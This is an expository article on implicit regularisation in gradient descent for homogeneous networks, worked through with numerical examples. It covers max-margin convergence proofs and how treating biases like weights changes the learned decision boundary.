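# Implicit regularisation by gradient descent in homogeneous networks, and whether biases are treated like weights

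## Weights, biases and homogeneous networks

Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though the loss contains no penalty that favours them. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters reproduce the training labels, and most of those settings would do badly on new data. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, still tends to reach settings that do well. Part of the explanation is that in homogeneous networks, a large family, gradient descent moves towards solutions that separate the two classes by a wide margin relative to the size of their parameters.

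A network's parameters are its weights and biases. Much of the theory covers networks without biases or measures only the size of the weights. Many practical networks have both, so it matters whether implicit regularisation affects them in the same way.

### Weights and biases

A linear model already contains both kinds. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, takes house prices as its example:

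price = w_area · area + w_age · age + b

The two numbers written w are weights, and each sets how much the predicted price changes when its feature changes by one unit. The number b is the bias, also called the offset or intercept, and it is the predicted price when every feature is zero. The bias matters even though no house has zero area, because without it the fitted plane would have to pass through the origin.

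A neuron in a network does the same sum and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. The commonest choice in this theory is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. With one layer of m such neurons and a single number x as input, the network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_mx + b_m).

*Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) uses this network. Neuron j is flat on one side of the point x = −b_j/w_j and sloped on the other, so it contributes one kink, a place where the function changes slope. The weights a_j and w_j determine how sharp the kink is, and the bias b_j, together with w_j, determines where it falls. If all the biases are zero, every kink falls at x = 0 and the graph of the function can only be two straight rays from the origin.

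Deeper networks repeat the step. In Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, layer l has a matrix of weights W_l and a vector of biases b_l. With no nonlinearity after the last layer, a network of L layers is

f(θ; x) = W_L σ( … W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ … ) + b_L,

where θ stands for all the weights and biases strung together into one long vector. The last bias, b_L, is the output bias. It bends nothing; it moves the whole function up or down.

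### Training, losses and margins

Suppose each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ that is either +1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f(θ; xᵢ) is its predicted class. The product qᵢ = yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the output moves further to the correct side of zero. The exponential loss on an example is e^(−qᵢ) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−qᵢ)). The two losses differ a good deal for wrong predictions but are almost equal for confident right ones. At qᵢ = 5, for example, they are 0.00674 and 0.00672. Theorems about one loss usually carry over to the other because the two are so close when qᵢ is large.

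Gradient descent lowers the total loss 𝓛 by repeated small steps,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇𝓛(θ(t)),

where η is the step size and the gradient ∇𝓛 lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇𝓛(θ). Many theorems concern gradient flow because, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes, it is often easier to analyse. The ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero. There the proofs replace the gradient with a set, the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits.

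Neither loss reaches zero at finite parameter values. If a linear classifier already gets every example right, doubling its weights doubles every qᵢ and lowers the loss again. Training can therefore continue indefinitely, and since the weights keep growing, only their direction can converge. The useful quantity in this phase is the margin, the smallest qᵢ over the training set. A positive margin means the network classifies every training example correctly.

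As Vardi points out, if a linear classifier has more input dimensions than examples and some direction separates the classes, then infinitely many do, but only some of them generalise. The same thing happens in regression, and a small example shows how the solution depends on the training method. Suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained with squared error on a single example, x = (1, 2) with target 5. Every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent starting at (0, 0) can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). With a small enough step, it converges to (1, 2), which has length √5 and is the shortest exact fit, even though the loss doesn't include the length of the weight vector. Starting at (2, −1) instead leads to (3, 1). In linear regression generally, gradient flow converges to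 the perfect fit closest to its starting point.

Implicit regularisation is regularisation that occurs without a term added to the loss to produce it. An example of explicit regularisation is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters.

Vardi treats "implicit bias" and "implicit regularization" as synonyms, and most of the literature uses the first, often in titles. In that phrase, "bias" means a tendency of the training method, not the parameter b, so a paper can describe the implicit bias of a network that has no biases. Using "implicit regularisation" for the tendency and "bias" for the parameter avoids confusion.

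### Homogeneity and Euler's identity

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network homogeneous of order L if, for every c above 0 and every input x,

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x).

Multiplying all the parameters by a positive c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is fixed. The sign of the output stays the same, so the predictions depend only on the direction of θ. But the margin also depends on the length of θ. If L is 3, doubling the parameters multiplies the margin by 8. Dividing the margin by ‖θ‖^L gives the normalised margin, which allows a fair comparison between directions. Maximising it over directions is equivalent to the max-margin problem, which is to find the smallest ‖θ‖ at which every example has q of at least 1. Lyu and Li's theorem connects gradient descent to this problem once the network fits the data.

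The proof leans throughout on one consequence of the definition, Euler's identity. To derive it, hold θ and x fixed and differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to c. By the chain rule the left side gives ∇f(cθ; x) · θ, where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. The right side gives L c^(L−1) f(θ; x). Setting c = 1 leaves

∇f(θ; x) · θ = L f(θ; x).

For a homogeneous network of order L, the dot product of the parameters and the gradient of the output with respect to them equals L times the output. For example, a single neuron aσ(wx) with a = 3, w = 2 and x = 1 has output 6. The derivative with respect to a is 2 and with respect to w is 3, so the dot product is 3·2 + 2·3 = 12. This is twice the output, as expected for a network of order 2.

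Telgarsky shows that in a deep ReLU network without biases, the inner product of each layer's weights with the gradient for those weights equals f. Summing over the L layers gives Lf, which explains the factor L. The identity also holds at points where a ReLU has no derivative. Because it holds at nearby differentiable points, it holds for limits of their gradients and for weighted averages of those limits.

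Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* that, conversely, a network satisfying Euler's identity at every θ is homogeneous. For such a network, g(c) = f(cθ; x) satisfies c·g′(c) = L·g(c), whose only solutions are multiples of c^L. The size of the error in Euler's identity is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a network is from being homogeneous.

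### Which biases preserve homogeneity

Substituting cθ for θ shows whether any given network is homogeneous. The only fact needed is that the ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c > 0.

A two-layer network without biases computes W₂σ(W₁x). Scaling the weights by c gives cW₂σ(cW₁x) = c²W₂σ(W₁x). Each further layer multiplies the output by another factor of c, so a network with L layers is homogeneous of order L.

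If only the first layer has biases, scaling all the parameters by c gives the hidden neurons cW₁x + cb₁ = c(W₁x + b₁), and the factor comes out as before. The network W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) is therefore still homogeneous of order 2, and an L-layer network with first-layer biases is still homogeneous of order L. The first-layer bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Lyu and Li remark that ReLU networks become homogeneous if one removes all the biases. This is sufficient but not necessary, and Vardi's version allows biases in the first hidden layer. That exception covers Boursier and Flammarion's sum of ReLU neurons.

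A bias in every layer breaks the property. With two layers, scaling all the parameters by c gives

c²W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + cb₂.

The first term grows by a factor of c² and the second only by c, so the sum doesn't scale as a single power of c. For example, if every quantity is a single number, with W₁ = b₁ = W₂ = 1, b₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 2 + 3 = 5. Doubling all four parameters gives 8 + 6 = 14, whereas a homogeneous network of order 2 would give 20. Euler's identity also fails, because the dot product of the gradient and the parameters is 7, while twice the output is 10. The difference of 3 equals the output bias, b₂.

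The fix is to scale biases in different layers by different amounts. If every weight is multiplied by c, the signal reaching the second layer is scaled by c, and that layer's weights scale it by c again, so b₂ must be multiplied by c². In general, a bias in layer l must be multiplied by c^l, and the whole output is then multiplied by c^L. In the example, doubling the other three parameters and multiplying b₂ by 4 gives 8 + 12 = 20. The corrected form of Euler's identity multiplies each bias by its layer number before taking the dot product, which gives 10 instead of the 7 above.

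Two later lines of work address networks with biases, which Lyu and Li left as an open question. In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) call a network quasi-homogeneous if its output scales uniformly under some set of scaling rates, one for each parameter. In the two-layer network, the output bias can have rate 1 and every other parameter rate ½, so the bias scales by c² when the others scale by c. Cai and colleagues instead keep a single scaling factor and tolerate an error. In their "near-homogeneous" networks, Euler's identity can be off by an amount that grows with the parameters, provided the power of that growth is lower than the network's order. The two-layer network meets this condition because its order is 2 and the error is b₂, which has power 1.

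### Three questions about biases

Published papers appear to disagree about whether gradient descent treats biases like weights. Boursier and Flammarion write that first-order updates, which use only gradients, "do not distinguish between bias and weight parameters", whereas Kunin and colleagues find that gradient flow "implicitly favors a subset of the parameters". Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one, although they can have different answers.

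Plain gradient descent applies the same update rule to biases and weights. Consider a neuron that computes z = w·x + b before its ReLU, and write δ for the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to z. The derivative with respect to the weight wᵢ is then δxᵢ, and with respect to the bias it is δ. Gradient descent subtracts η times each of these, where η is the step size, so a bias is updated like a weight whose input is always 1. Some training set-ups treat biases differently, by giving them their own step size or exempting them from weight decay.

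Even when training updates weights and biases by the same rule, the norm it keeps small may not count them equally. Boursier and Flammarion measure a network by the sum of a_j² + w_j² + b_j² over its neurons, so a bias of 2 adds as much as a weight of 2, while the earlier studies they build on left out the b_j². In Kunin and colleagues' setting, every parameter follows the same gradient flow, yet the norm in the max-margin problem they derive can, under conditions on the data, contain only the output biases. Homogeneity links the update rule to the norm. The ordinary norm of all the parameters is the natural one only when they all scale at the same rate, as they do with first-layer biases.

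Many settings of θ compute the same function f, so changing the norm might change the learned parameters without changing the predictions. Boursier and Flammarion report a common belief that penalising the biases or sparing them leads to much the same fit. Their analysis shows that the choice can change which function has the smallest norm, because a kink far from x = 0 needs a bias that is large relative to its weight. That bias adds to the norm only if the norm includes biases.

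## The intercept of a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough that all three questions can be answered exactly. Gradient descent updates the bias by the same rule as the weights, the norm it keeps small includes the bias, and including the bias changes how some inputs are labelled. The size of that change depends on the units of the data.

### Why gradient descent finds the maximum margin

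Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a classifier f(x) = w·x with no bias. They proved that if some weight vector separates the two classes, gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss turns w towards the max-margin solution, which is the shortest w with yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. This solution is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM).

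It helps to fold the labels into the inputs by writing zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, so that each example's q is just w·zᵢ. For the exponential loss, a gradient descent step then moves w in the direction

−∇𝓛(w) = Σ e^(−w·zᵢ) zᵢ.

The first step of the argument is that w must grow without limit. Let u be any vector that separates the data, so that u·zᵢ > 0 for every i. The dot product of u with the sum above is a sum of positive numbers, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with a small enough step size, always drives the gradient towards zero. Both can be true only if every w·zᵢ goes to infinity, which means the length of w does too.

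As w grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. Suppose w is g times a fixed vector that gives one example a q of 1 and another a q of 1.5. Their coefficients in the sum are e^(−g) and e^(−1.5g), so the first is larger by a factor of e^(0.5g), which is about 12 at g = 5 and about 22,000 at g = 20. Eventually only the examples tied for the smallest margin, called the support vectors, noticeably affect the direction of the updates.

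Since w becomes arbitrarily long, its starting value stops mattering, and its direction becomes that of a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescale this limit so that its smallest margin is 1 and call it ŵ. Then ŵ = Σ αᵢzᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ is zero unless ŵ·zᵢ = 1. These are the KKT conditions for the max-margin problem. In a linear model they guarantee the best solution, as a short calculation shows. If v is any other vector with v·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i, then

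v·ŵ = Σ αᵢ v·zᵢ ≥ Σ αᵢ = Σ αᵢ ŵ·zᵢ = ‖ŵ‖².

Since v·ŵ is at most ‖v‖‖ŵ‖, v is at least as long as ŵ.

This sketch assumes that the direction of w converges. To prove that it does, Soudry and colleagues write w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where t counts the steps and log is the natural logarithm, and show that ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. In degenerate cases, where an example lies exactly on the margin but has αᵢ = 0, ρ(t) can grow, though no faster than log log t. The ŵ log t term is consistent with the updates. If w is about ŵ log t, the loss on a support vector is about 1/t, so each step adds a vector proportional to ŵ/t, and the sum of 1/t grows like log t.

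The limit doesn't depend on the starting point or the step size, provided the step size is small enough. With squared loss, the limit does depend on the starting point, as the example in the previous section showed. The proof requires the loss to have an exponential tail, and extending the result to networks with several layers takes further work.

### Why convergence is slow

The main term, ŵ log t, grows only logarithmically while the remainder stays about the same size, so the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

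Soudry and colleagues show that these rates are tight with an example that can be solved by hand. There is one training example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and the loss is exponential. Under gradient flow w₁ grows at the rate e^(−w₁) and w₂ never changes, so

w₁(t) = log(t + e^(w₁(0))).

The max-margin direction is (1, 0). If training starts at (0, 1), the weight vector is 8.2 degrees from the max-margin direction at t = 1,000 and 4.1 degrees from it at t = 1,000,000. Over that interval, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand, but the angle only halves.

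If the max-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the loss on that example keeps rising as the norm of w grows, so the validation loss rises like log t even while the classifier improves. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. However, the theorem doesn't cover the whole network. Most of the improvement also came early, since the error was already 9.1% at epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images.

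### Adding the intercept

The theorem is for classifiers of the form w·x, but most linear classifiers also have an intercept b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that the intercept "can be absorbed into the features". If we treat b as the weight on a constant input of 1, then w·x + b becomes (w, b)·(x, 1), and the theorem applies without any change to the proof.

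But the theorem now concerns the length of the longer vector. As Soudry and colleagues point out, gradient descent tends towards the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² + b² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i,

whereas the standard SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone under the same constraints. In the SVM the intercept is free: it can take any value at no cost.

Two training examples are enough to separate the two problems. Let the input be a single number, with x = 4 labelled +1 and x = −1 labelled −1. The constraints are

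4w + b ≥ 1 and w − b ≥ 1.

With a free intercept, only w has to be small. Adding the constraints gives 5w ≥ 2, so the smallest possible w is 0.4, and both constraints then force b = −0.6. The boundary between the classes, where wx + b = 0, is at x = 1.5, halfway between the examples and 2.5 from each.

Minimising w² + b² instead means finding the point closest to the origin in the (w, b) plane that satisfies both constraints. The closest point satisfying w − b ≥ 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which also satisfies the other constraint because 4(0.5) − 0.5 = 1.5. It is therefore the solution, and the boundary is at x = 1. Its squared length is 0.5, compared with 0.52 for the SVM's solution. Gradient descent's solution has a larger weight than the SVM's and a bias that is smaller in magnitude.

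The two classifiers assign opposite labels to every input between 1 and 1.5. At x = 1.2, for example, the SVM's output is −0.12 and the limit of gradient descent gives +0.1. Counting the bias in the norm therefore changes the learned function as well as the parameters. It also changes the set of support vectors. Both examples are support vectors of the SVM, but x = −1 alone determines the limit of gradient descent.

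The boundary approaches that limit slowly. Under gradient flow from w = b = 0 with the exponential loss, the equations for this example have an exact solution. The boundary is at 0.76 when the total loss has fallen to about 10⁻³, at 0.87 when it reaches 10⁻⁶, and at only 0.93 when it reaches 10⁻¹².

### Changing the constant input or the bias's learning rate

The constant input can be any positive number c. If its weight is v, the intercept is b = cv. Gradient descent then minimises w² + v², which equals w² + b²/c², so a given intercept adds less to the sum when c is larger.

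Using a constant input of c is the same as keeping the input at 1 and multiplying the bias's learning rate by c². If v is the weight on the constant input, then b = cv, and by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to v is c times its derivative with respect to b. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes v by −ηc ∂𝓛/∂b, which changes b by −ηc² ∂𝓛/∂b.

In the two-point example, suppose only the constraint from x = −1 is active. The minimum of w² + b²/c² on the line w − b = 1 is at w = 1/(1 + c²) and b = −c²/(1 + c²), which puts the boundary at x = c². The other constraint holds as long as c² is at most 1.5. For larger c², both constraints are active and the solution is the SVM's, with the boundary at x = 1.5.

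| Bias's learning rate, relative to the weight's (c²) | w | b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bias fixed at zero) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 |

This happens when x = −1 dominates the gradient late in training. Each step then lowers b by c² times as much as it raises w, so the boundary, −b/w, tends to c². If the boundary moves past the midpoint, x = 4 becomes the harder example and its gradient pushes the boundary back.

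The same penalty follows from a more general theorem about steepest descent, a family of methods in which each step is the best one of a given length, measured in a chosen norm. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), steepest descent under the exponential loss tends to the max-margin solution for that norm, if the solution is unique. When the bias's learning rate is c² times the weight's, gradient descent is steepest descent in the norm √(w² + b²/c²).

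Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, use the same idea for classifiers with many classes. They write the penalty as ‖W‖² + ρ‖b‖², where W holds the weights and b has one entry per class. They define ρ as the square of the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the biases', but the chain rule gives the ratio unsquared. The two-point example confirms this, since the boundary moves in proportion to the bias's learning rate, not its square.

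In SVM software, the same constant is a setting, although there the penalty is an explicit part of the objective. The machine-learning library scikit-learn calls it intercept_scaling and sets it to 1 by default. The documentation warns that the underlying solver, liblinear, penalises the intercept like any other weight. *SVM fundamentals*, a guide from the computer-vision library VLFeat, explains that a large constant makes the shrinkage of the bias negligible but leaves the problem numerically unbalanced. It suggests scaling every input vector to length 1 and choosing a constant between 1 and 10.

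Soudry and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent requires a step size below a limit that is inversely proportional to the square of the data matrix's largest singular value, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector. When c is large, the constant input dominates that value and the limit shrinks as 1/c². The bias then learns at a reasonable speed but the weights barely move, so a model with a nearly unpenalised intercept needs much more training.

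### Rescaling and centring the inputs

Changing the units of x also changes how heavily the intercept is penalised relative to the weight. Suppose the two inputs are positions in metres, and multiply both by s to express them in another unit. To produce the same outputs, the weight must become w/s, while b is unchanged. Gradient descent therefore minimises w²/s² + b², which is equivalent to minimising w² + s²b². Multiplying the inputs by s thus has the same effect as using a constant input of 1/s. Converted back to metres, the boundary is at the smaller of 1/s² and 1.5.

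In centimetres, the examples are at 400 and −100, and the boundary tends to 0.0001 metres. In kilometres, they are at 0.004 and −0.001, and the boundary tends to the midpoint, 1.5 metres. The physical positions, the labels and the training rule are the same in both cases. The SVM with a free intercept puts the boundary at 1.5 metres whatever the unit.

The sum w² + b² adds two quantities with different units. If the input is measured in metres, the bias has units of output and the weight has units of output per metre, so their relative size depends on the unit of length. The claim that gradient descent treats the bias like a weight is therefore about the bias relative to the scale of the inputs. Even with the same learning rate and the same place in the norm as the weight, the bias can be almost unconstrained or almost unusable, depending on that scale.

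Ordinary weights have the same problem when their features come in different units. In one experiment, Soudry and colleagues multiplied one of two input features by 20, and gradient descent then converged toward the max-margin solution of the rescaled data. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) describes a case where the scaling implicit in plain gradient descent led it to misclassify a test point. The data were synthetic and spread more in some directions than in others, and rescaling the updates by the inverse of the data's covariance gave a classifier closer to the best possible one. The issue is easier to overlook with a bias, because its input is 1 by convention and people don't usually think of it as having a unit.

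Shifting the inputs also matters. An unpenalised intercept can absorb any shift, because replacing x by x − m and b by b + wm changes neither the outputs nor the penalty. seanv507, a contributor to the statistics forum Cross Validated, makes this point about ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, and notes that the equivalence fails if the penalty includes the constant term. It fails for gradient descent for the same reason.

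Centring, which subtracts the mean from every input, removes the discrepancy in the two-point example. The mean is 1.5, so the examples move to 2.5 and −2.5. The solution is then w = 0.4 with b = 0 under either norm, since a bias of zero adds nothing to either, and the boundary in the original coordinates is at 1.5.

That depends on the two classes being the same size. Suppose the training set contains three copies of the example at −1 and one at 4. The copies add no constraints, so the SVM's boundary is still at 1.5, but the mean is now 0.25. After centring, the inputs are at 3.75 and −1.25, and gradient descent puts the boundary at 0.8, or 1.05 in the original coordinates. Dividing the centred inputs by their standard deviation, about 2.17, reduces the implicit penalty on the intercept relative to the weight, which is enough to move the boundary back to 1.5. Standardising the inputs often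 reduces the difference between the two problems, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree.

### When the intercept affects accuracy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed the SVM training algorithm Pegasos, describe the constant-input method as solving "a relatively different optimization problem", but leaving the intercept unpenalised gives their algorithm a slower guaranteed rate of convergence. They used no intercept in their experiments and report that adding an unpenalised one made no significant difference to predictive performance on any of their datasets, though they say an intercept could clearly help on other problems. On the datasets they tested, a moderately penalised intercept is therefore unlikely to do much worse than an unpenalised one or none.

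It can also make the classifier much less accurate on some classes. Mor and Carmon analyse data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions and some classes have many more examples than others. They train with cross-entropy, the multiclass logistic loss, to which Soudry and colleagues' theorem extends. As d goes to infinity, with the biases fixed at zero, the classifier still scores the correct class above any given rival for more than half of each class's examples. If the classifier learns biases at any fixed relative learning rate, its error on the worst class tends to 100%. Simulations with d = 100,000 are consistent with these results.

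This happens because, in Mor and Carmon's model, the part of the score that identifies the class shrinks like 1/√d, while the gap between the biases of a large class and a small one does not shrink. In high dimensions the biases therefore determine the prediction, and they favour the large class. The biases go from harmless to ruinous when ρ is around √d. With the corrected formula for ρ, they would have to learn roughly 300 times more slowly than the weights at d = 100,000 to be harmless. Mor and Carmon also find that learned biases can improve accuracy if the loss requires larger margins for the smaller classes, so the damage comes from combining the biases with the standard loss.

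## Why training a homogeneous network raises its margin

In a linear classifier, each example always pushes the weights in the same direction, zᵢ. In a network with hidden layers, an example pushes the parameters along the gradient of the network's output, which changes as the parameters move. The max-margin problem is also no longer convex, so a point that meets the KKT conditions may not be the best solution. Homogeneity is enough to show that the normalised margin rises late in training, up to a small smoothing error, and that the parameters approach the direction of a KKT point. It is not enough to show that this point is the best solution, which depends on the architecture, the width and the starting values.

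### The theorem and its assumptions

Lyu and Li consider gradient flow on the exponential loss. They assume that the network is homogeneous of some order L, that its output is regular enough for the chain rule to hold at almost every moment of training (using the Clarke subdifferential where needed), and that the total loss is below 1 at some time t₀.

The condition on the loss ensures that the network classifies every training example correctly. If the sum of the terms e^(−qᵢ) is below 1, then so is each term, which makes every qᵢ positive. A network can classify every example correctly without meeting the condition. For example, a thousand examples with qᵢ = 5 have a total loss of 6.7. The theorem therefore applies to a late phase of training, and proving that training reaches this phase requires a separate argument. For the logistic loss, the threshold is log 2, the loss on one example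 with an output of zero.

From t₀ onwards, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls, and it rises whenever the parameters are changing direction. The loss tends to zero and the parameter norm tends to infinity. Every limit direction, meaning a direction that θ/‖θ‖ comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times, is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem.

Lyu and Li prove similar results for gradient descent with small enough steps, but they assume the output is twice continuously differentiable away from θ = 0. This excludes ReLU networks, and they left the question open for gradient descent on those networks.

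### Smoothing the margin

The plain normalised margin can fall for a while during training. It depends only on the example with the smallest qᵢ, whereas the gradient adds up contributions from all the examples. A large group with slightly bigger margins can outweigh the worst example and move the parameters in a direction that makes it worse still. The proof therefore uses a quantity built from the loss itself,

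S(θ) = log(1/𝓛(θ)) / ‖θ‖^L.

To see that S is close to the normalised margin, write q_min for the smallest qᵢ and n for the number of examples. The loss is at least e^(−q_min), its largest term, and at most n times that. Taking logarithms gives

q_min − log n ≤ log(1/𝓛) ≤ q_min.

If two examples have q = 5 and q = 7, for instance, log(1/𝓛) is 4.87, close to the smaller value, 5. The error is never more than log n, and dividing by ‖θ‖^L shrinks it to zero as the norm grows.

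With a single training example there is no error, and the rise in S is easy to follow. For example, a ReLU neuron aσ(wx) with a = 3 and w = 2 has output aw = 6 on the example x = 1 with label +1. Its squared norm is 13, so the normalised margin is 6/13, or 0.46. Gradient flow changes a at the rate e^(−q)w and w at the rate e^(−q)a, which keeps a² − w² fixed at 5, so the ratio of a to w approaches 1 as both grow. The normalised margin is 0.490 when the output reaches 12 and 0.497 when it reaches 24. It approaches 0.5, the largest value possible for any a and w.

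### Why the smoothed margin cannot fall

Write r for the norm ‖θ‖ and u for the direction θ/r, so that θ = ru. Gradient flow on the exponential loss moves the parameters at the velocity

dθ/dt = Σ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ.

Taking the dot product of both sides with θ shows how fast the norm grows. The left side becomes r dr/dt, which is half the rate of change of r². On the right, Euler's identity turns each θ · ∇qᵢ into Lqᵢ. Hence

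r dr/dt = Lν, where ν = Σ qᵢe^(−qᵢ).

This step depends on homogeneity, which leaves only the margins on the right side. The margins are all positive after t₀, so the norm always increases. In a general network, the right side would still contain the gradients of the output, which have no fixed relation to the margins.

The velocity splits into a radial part along u, with length dr/dt, and a tangential part at right angles to u, with length r‖du/dt‖. The radial part rescales the network's outputs without changing any prediction, while the tangential part changes the function. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, so by Pythagoras's theorem

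−d𝓛/dt = (dr/dt)² + r²‖du/dt‖².

The last ingredient is the rate of change of log S, which equals log log(1/𝓛) − L log r. Differentiating gives

d(log S)/dt = (−d𝓛/dt) / (𝓛 log(1/𝓛)) − (L/r) dr/dt.

Every qᵢ is at least log(1/𝓛), so ν is at least 𝓛 log(1/𝓛). Putting ν in the denominator can therefore only make the first term smaller. After that change, the radial part of the velocity contributes (dr/dt)²/ν. Because dr/dt = Lν/r, this is the same as (L/r) dr/dt, and it cancels the term that was subtracted. Only the tangential part remains:

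d(log S)/dt ≥ r²‖du/dt‖² / ν ≥ 0.

Lengthening θ lowers the loss, which raises S, but it also raises the denominator of S, which lowers S. In a homogeneous network, the increase is always at least as large as the decrease. Any change in the direction of θ during training raises S further.

The same formulas show that the loss tends to zero. Suppose it stayed above some positive level. The norm would then stay bounded, because S has not fallen and so r^L is at most log(1/𝓛)/S(t₀). The loss falls at a rate of at least (dr/dt)² = L²ν²/r². With the norm bounded, this rate would stay above a fixed positive number, so the loss would eventually drop below the assumed level. Since parameters of bounded norm can produce only bounded outputs, the norm must tend to infinity as the loss tends to zero.

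### Why limit directions are KKT points

A rising margin could still level off at an arbitrary direction. To exclude this, Lyu and Li look at the angle φ between the parameters and their velocity. Its tangent is the tangential speed divided by the radial speed, and in terms of φ the inequality for S becomes

d(log S)/dt ≥ L tan²φ · d(log r)/dt.

S never exceeds the largest normalised margin that the network can attain, which is finite, so log S can rise only by a finite amount. Integrating both sides gives

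∫ tan²φ d(log r) ≤ (1/L) log(S_∞/S(t₀)),

where S_∞ is the limit of S. The right side is finite, but log r goes to infinity. The angle must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero again and again, however late in training one looks.

At a moment when φ is zero, θ points in exactly the same direction as its velocity, so it is a positive multiple of Σ e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ. Now shorten θ until its margin is 1. Homogeneity ensures that this rescaling changes the lengths of the gradients but not their directions, so the shortened vector θ* satisfies

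θ* = Σ λᵢ∇qᵢ(θ*), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

That is one of the two KKT conditions. The other is that λᵢ is zero for every example whose margin at θ* exceeds 1. Each λᵢ is proportional to e^(−qᵢ), with qᵢ evaluated before the shortening. Examples with larger margins therefore lose their influence as the norm grows, as they do in a linear classifier.

In practice φ is small rather than zero and the loss is positive, so both conditions hold only approximately. The errors depend on φ and 1/log(1/𝓛), which both become small at suitably chosen late times. For every limit direction, some of these times occur when the network's direction is close to it. This is because once S has almost stopped rising, φ must be tiny at some point while the norm grows by just a few per cent, and the direction can't move far in that time.

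The final step goes from approximate KKT points to an exact one. This requires a technical property of the constraints, which holds because, by Euler's identity, moving in the direction of θ raises the margin at the positive rate L for any example whose margin is exactly 1.

### Settling on a single direction

The theorem doesn't show that the parameters converge to a single direction. The total distance that u travels is ∫ tan φ d(log r), but the proof bounds only ∫ tan²φ d(log r). If tan φ shrank like 1/log r, for example, the second integral would be finite but the first infinite, so the direction could keep changing forever. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function, based on the "Mexican hat" function, for which gradient flow circles endlessly.

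In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that this can't happen in the networks people usually train. They also assume that the output is definable in an o-minimal structure. Roughly, this means it belongs to a family of functions that is closed under operations such as addition and composition, and whose members can't oscillate endlessly. Polynomials, exponentials, ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling all qualify, but the Mexican hat doesn't.

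Their proof uses an increasing function Ψ, with Ψ(0) = 0, such that late in training the speed of u is at most a constant times the rate at which Ψ(S_∞ − S) falls. Since Ψ(S_∞ − S) starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, u has only a finite distance left to travel. The direction therefore converges, and so does the normalised margin of every training example.

If the gradients of the output also change at a locally bounded rate, Ji and Telgarsky show that φ tends to zero, rather than only coming close to zero at selected times. Squared ReLUs meet this condition, but ordinary ones don't. They also trained a version of the image classifier AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous of order 5, on CIFAR-10, and its normalised margins levelled off as the theorem predicts. The normalised margins of DenseNet also levelled off, although it has biases and skip connections and the theorem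 doesn't cover it.

In *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019), Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues independently reached the KKT conditions for gradient descent on smooth homogeneous models, but they assumed more than Lyu and Li. They assumed that the loss tends to zero, that the parameters' direction and the relative sizes of the losses on different examples converge, and that the gradients at the support vectors are linearly independent. Lyu and Li prove that the loss tends to zero and do not need the other conditions.

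### Where the first-layer biases enter

The proof treats all coordinates of θ alike. It uses the length of θ, the gradient with respect to all of θ, and homogeneity under a common scaling. In a network with biases only in the first layer, every bias is one of those coordinates, so the squared norm in the max-margin problem is the sum of the squares of all the weights and biases, each with coefficient 1.

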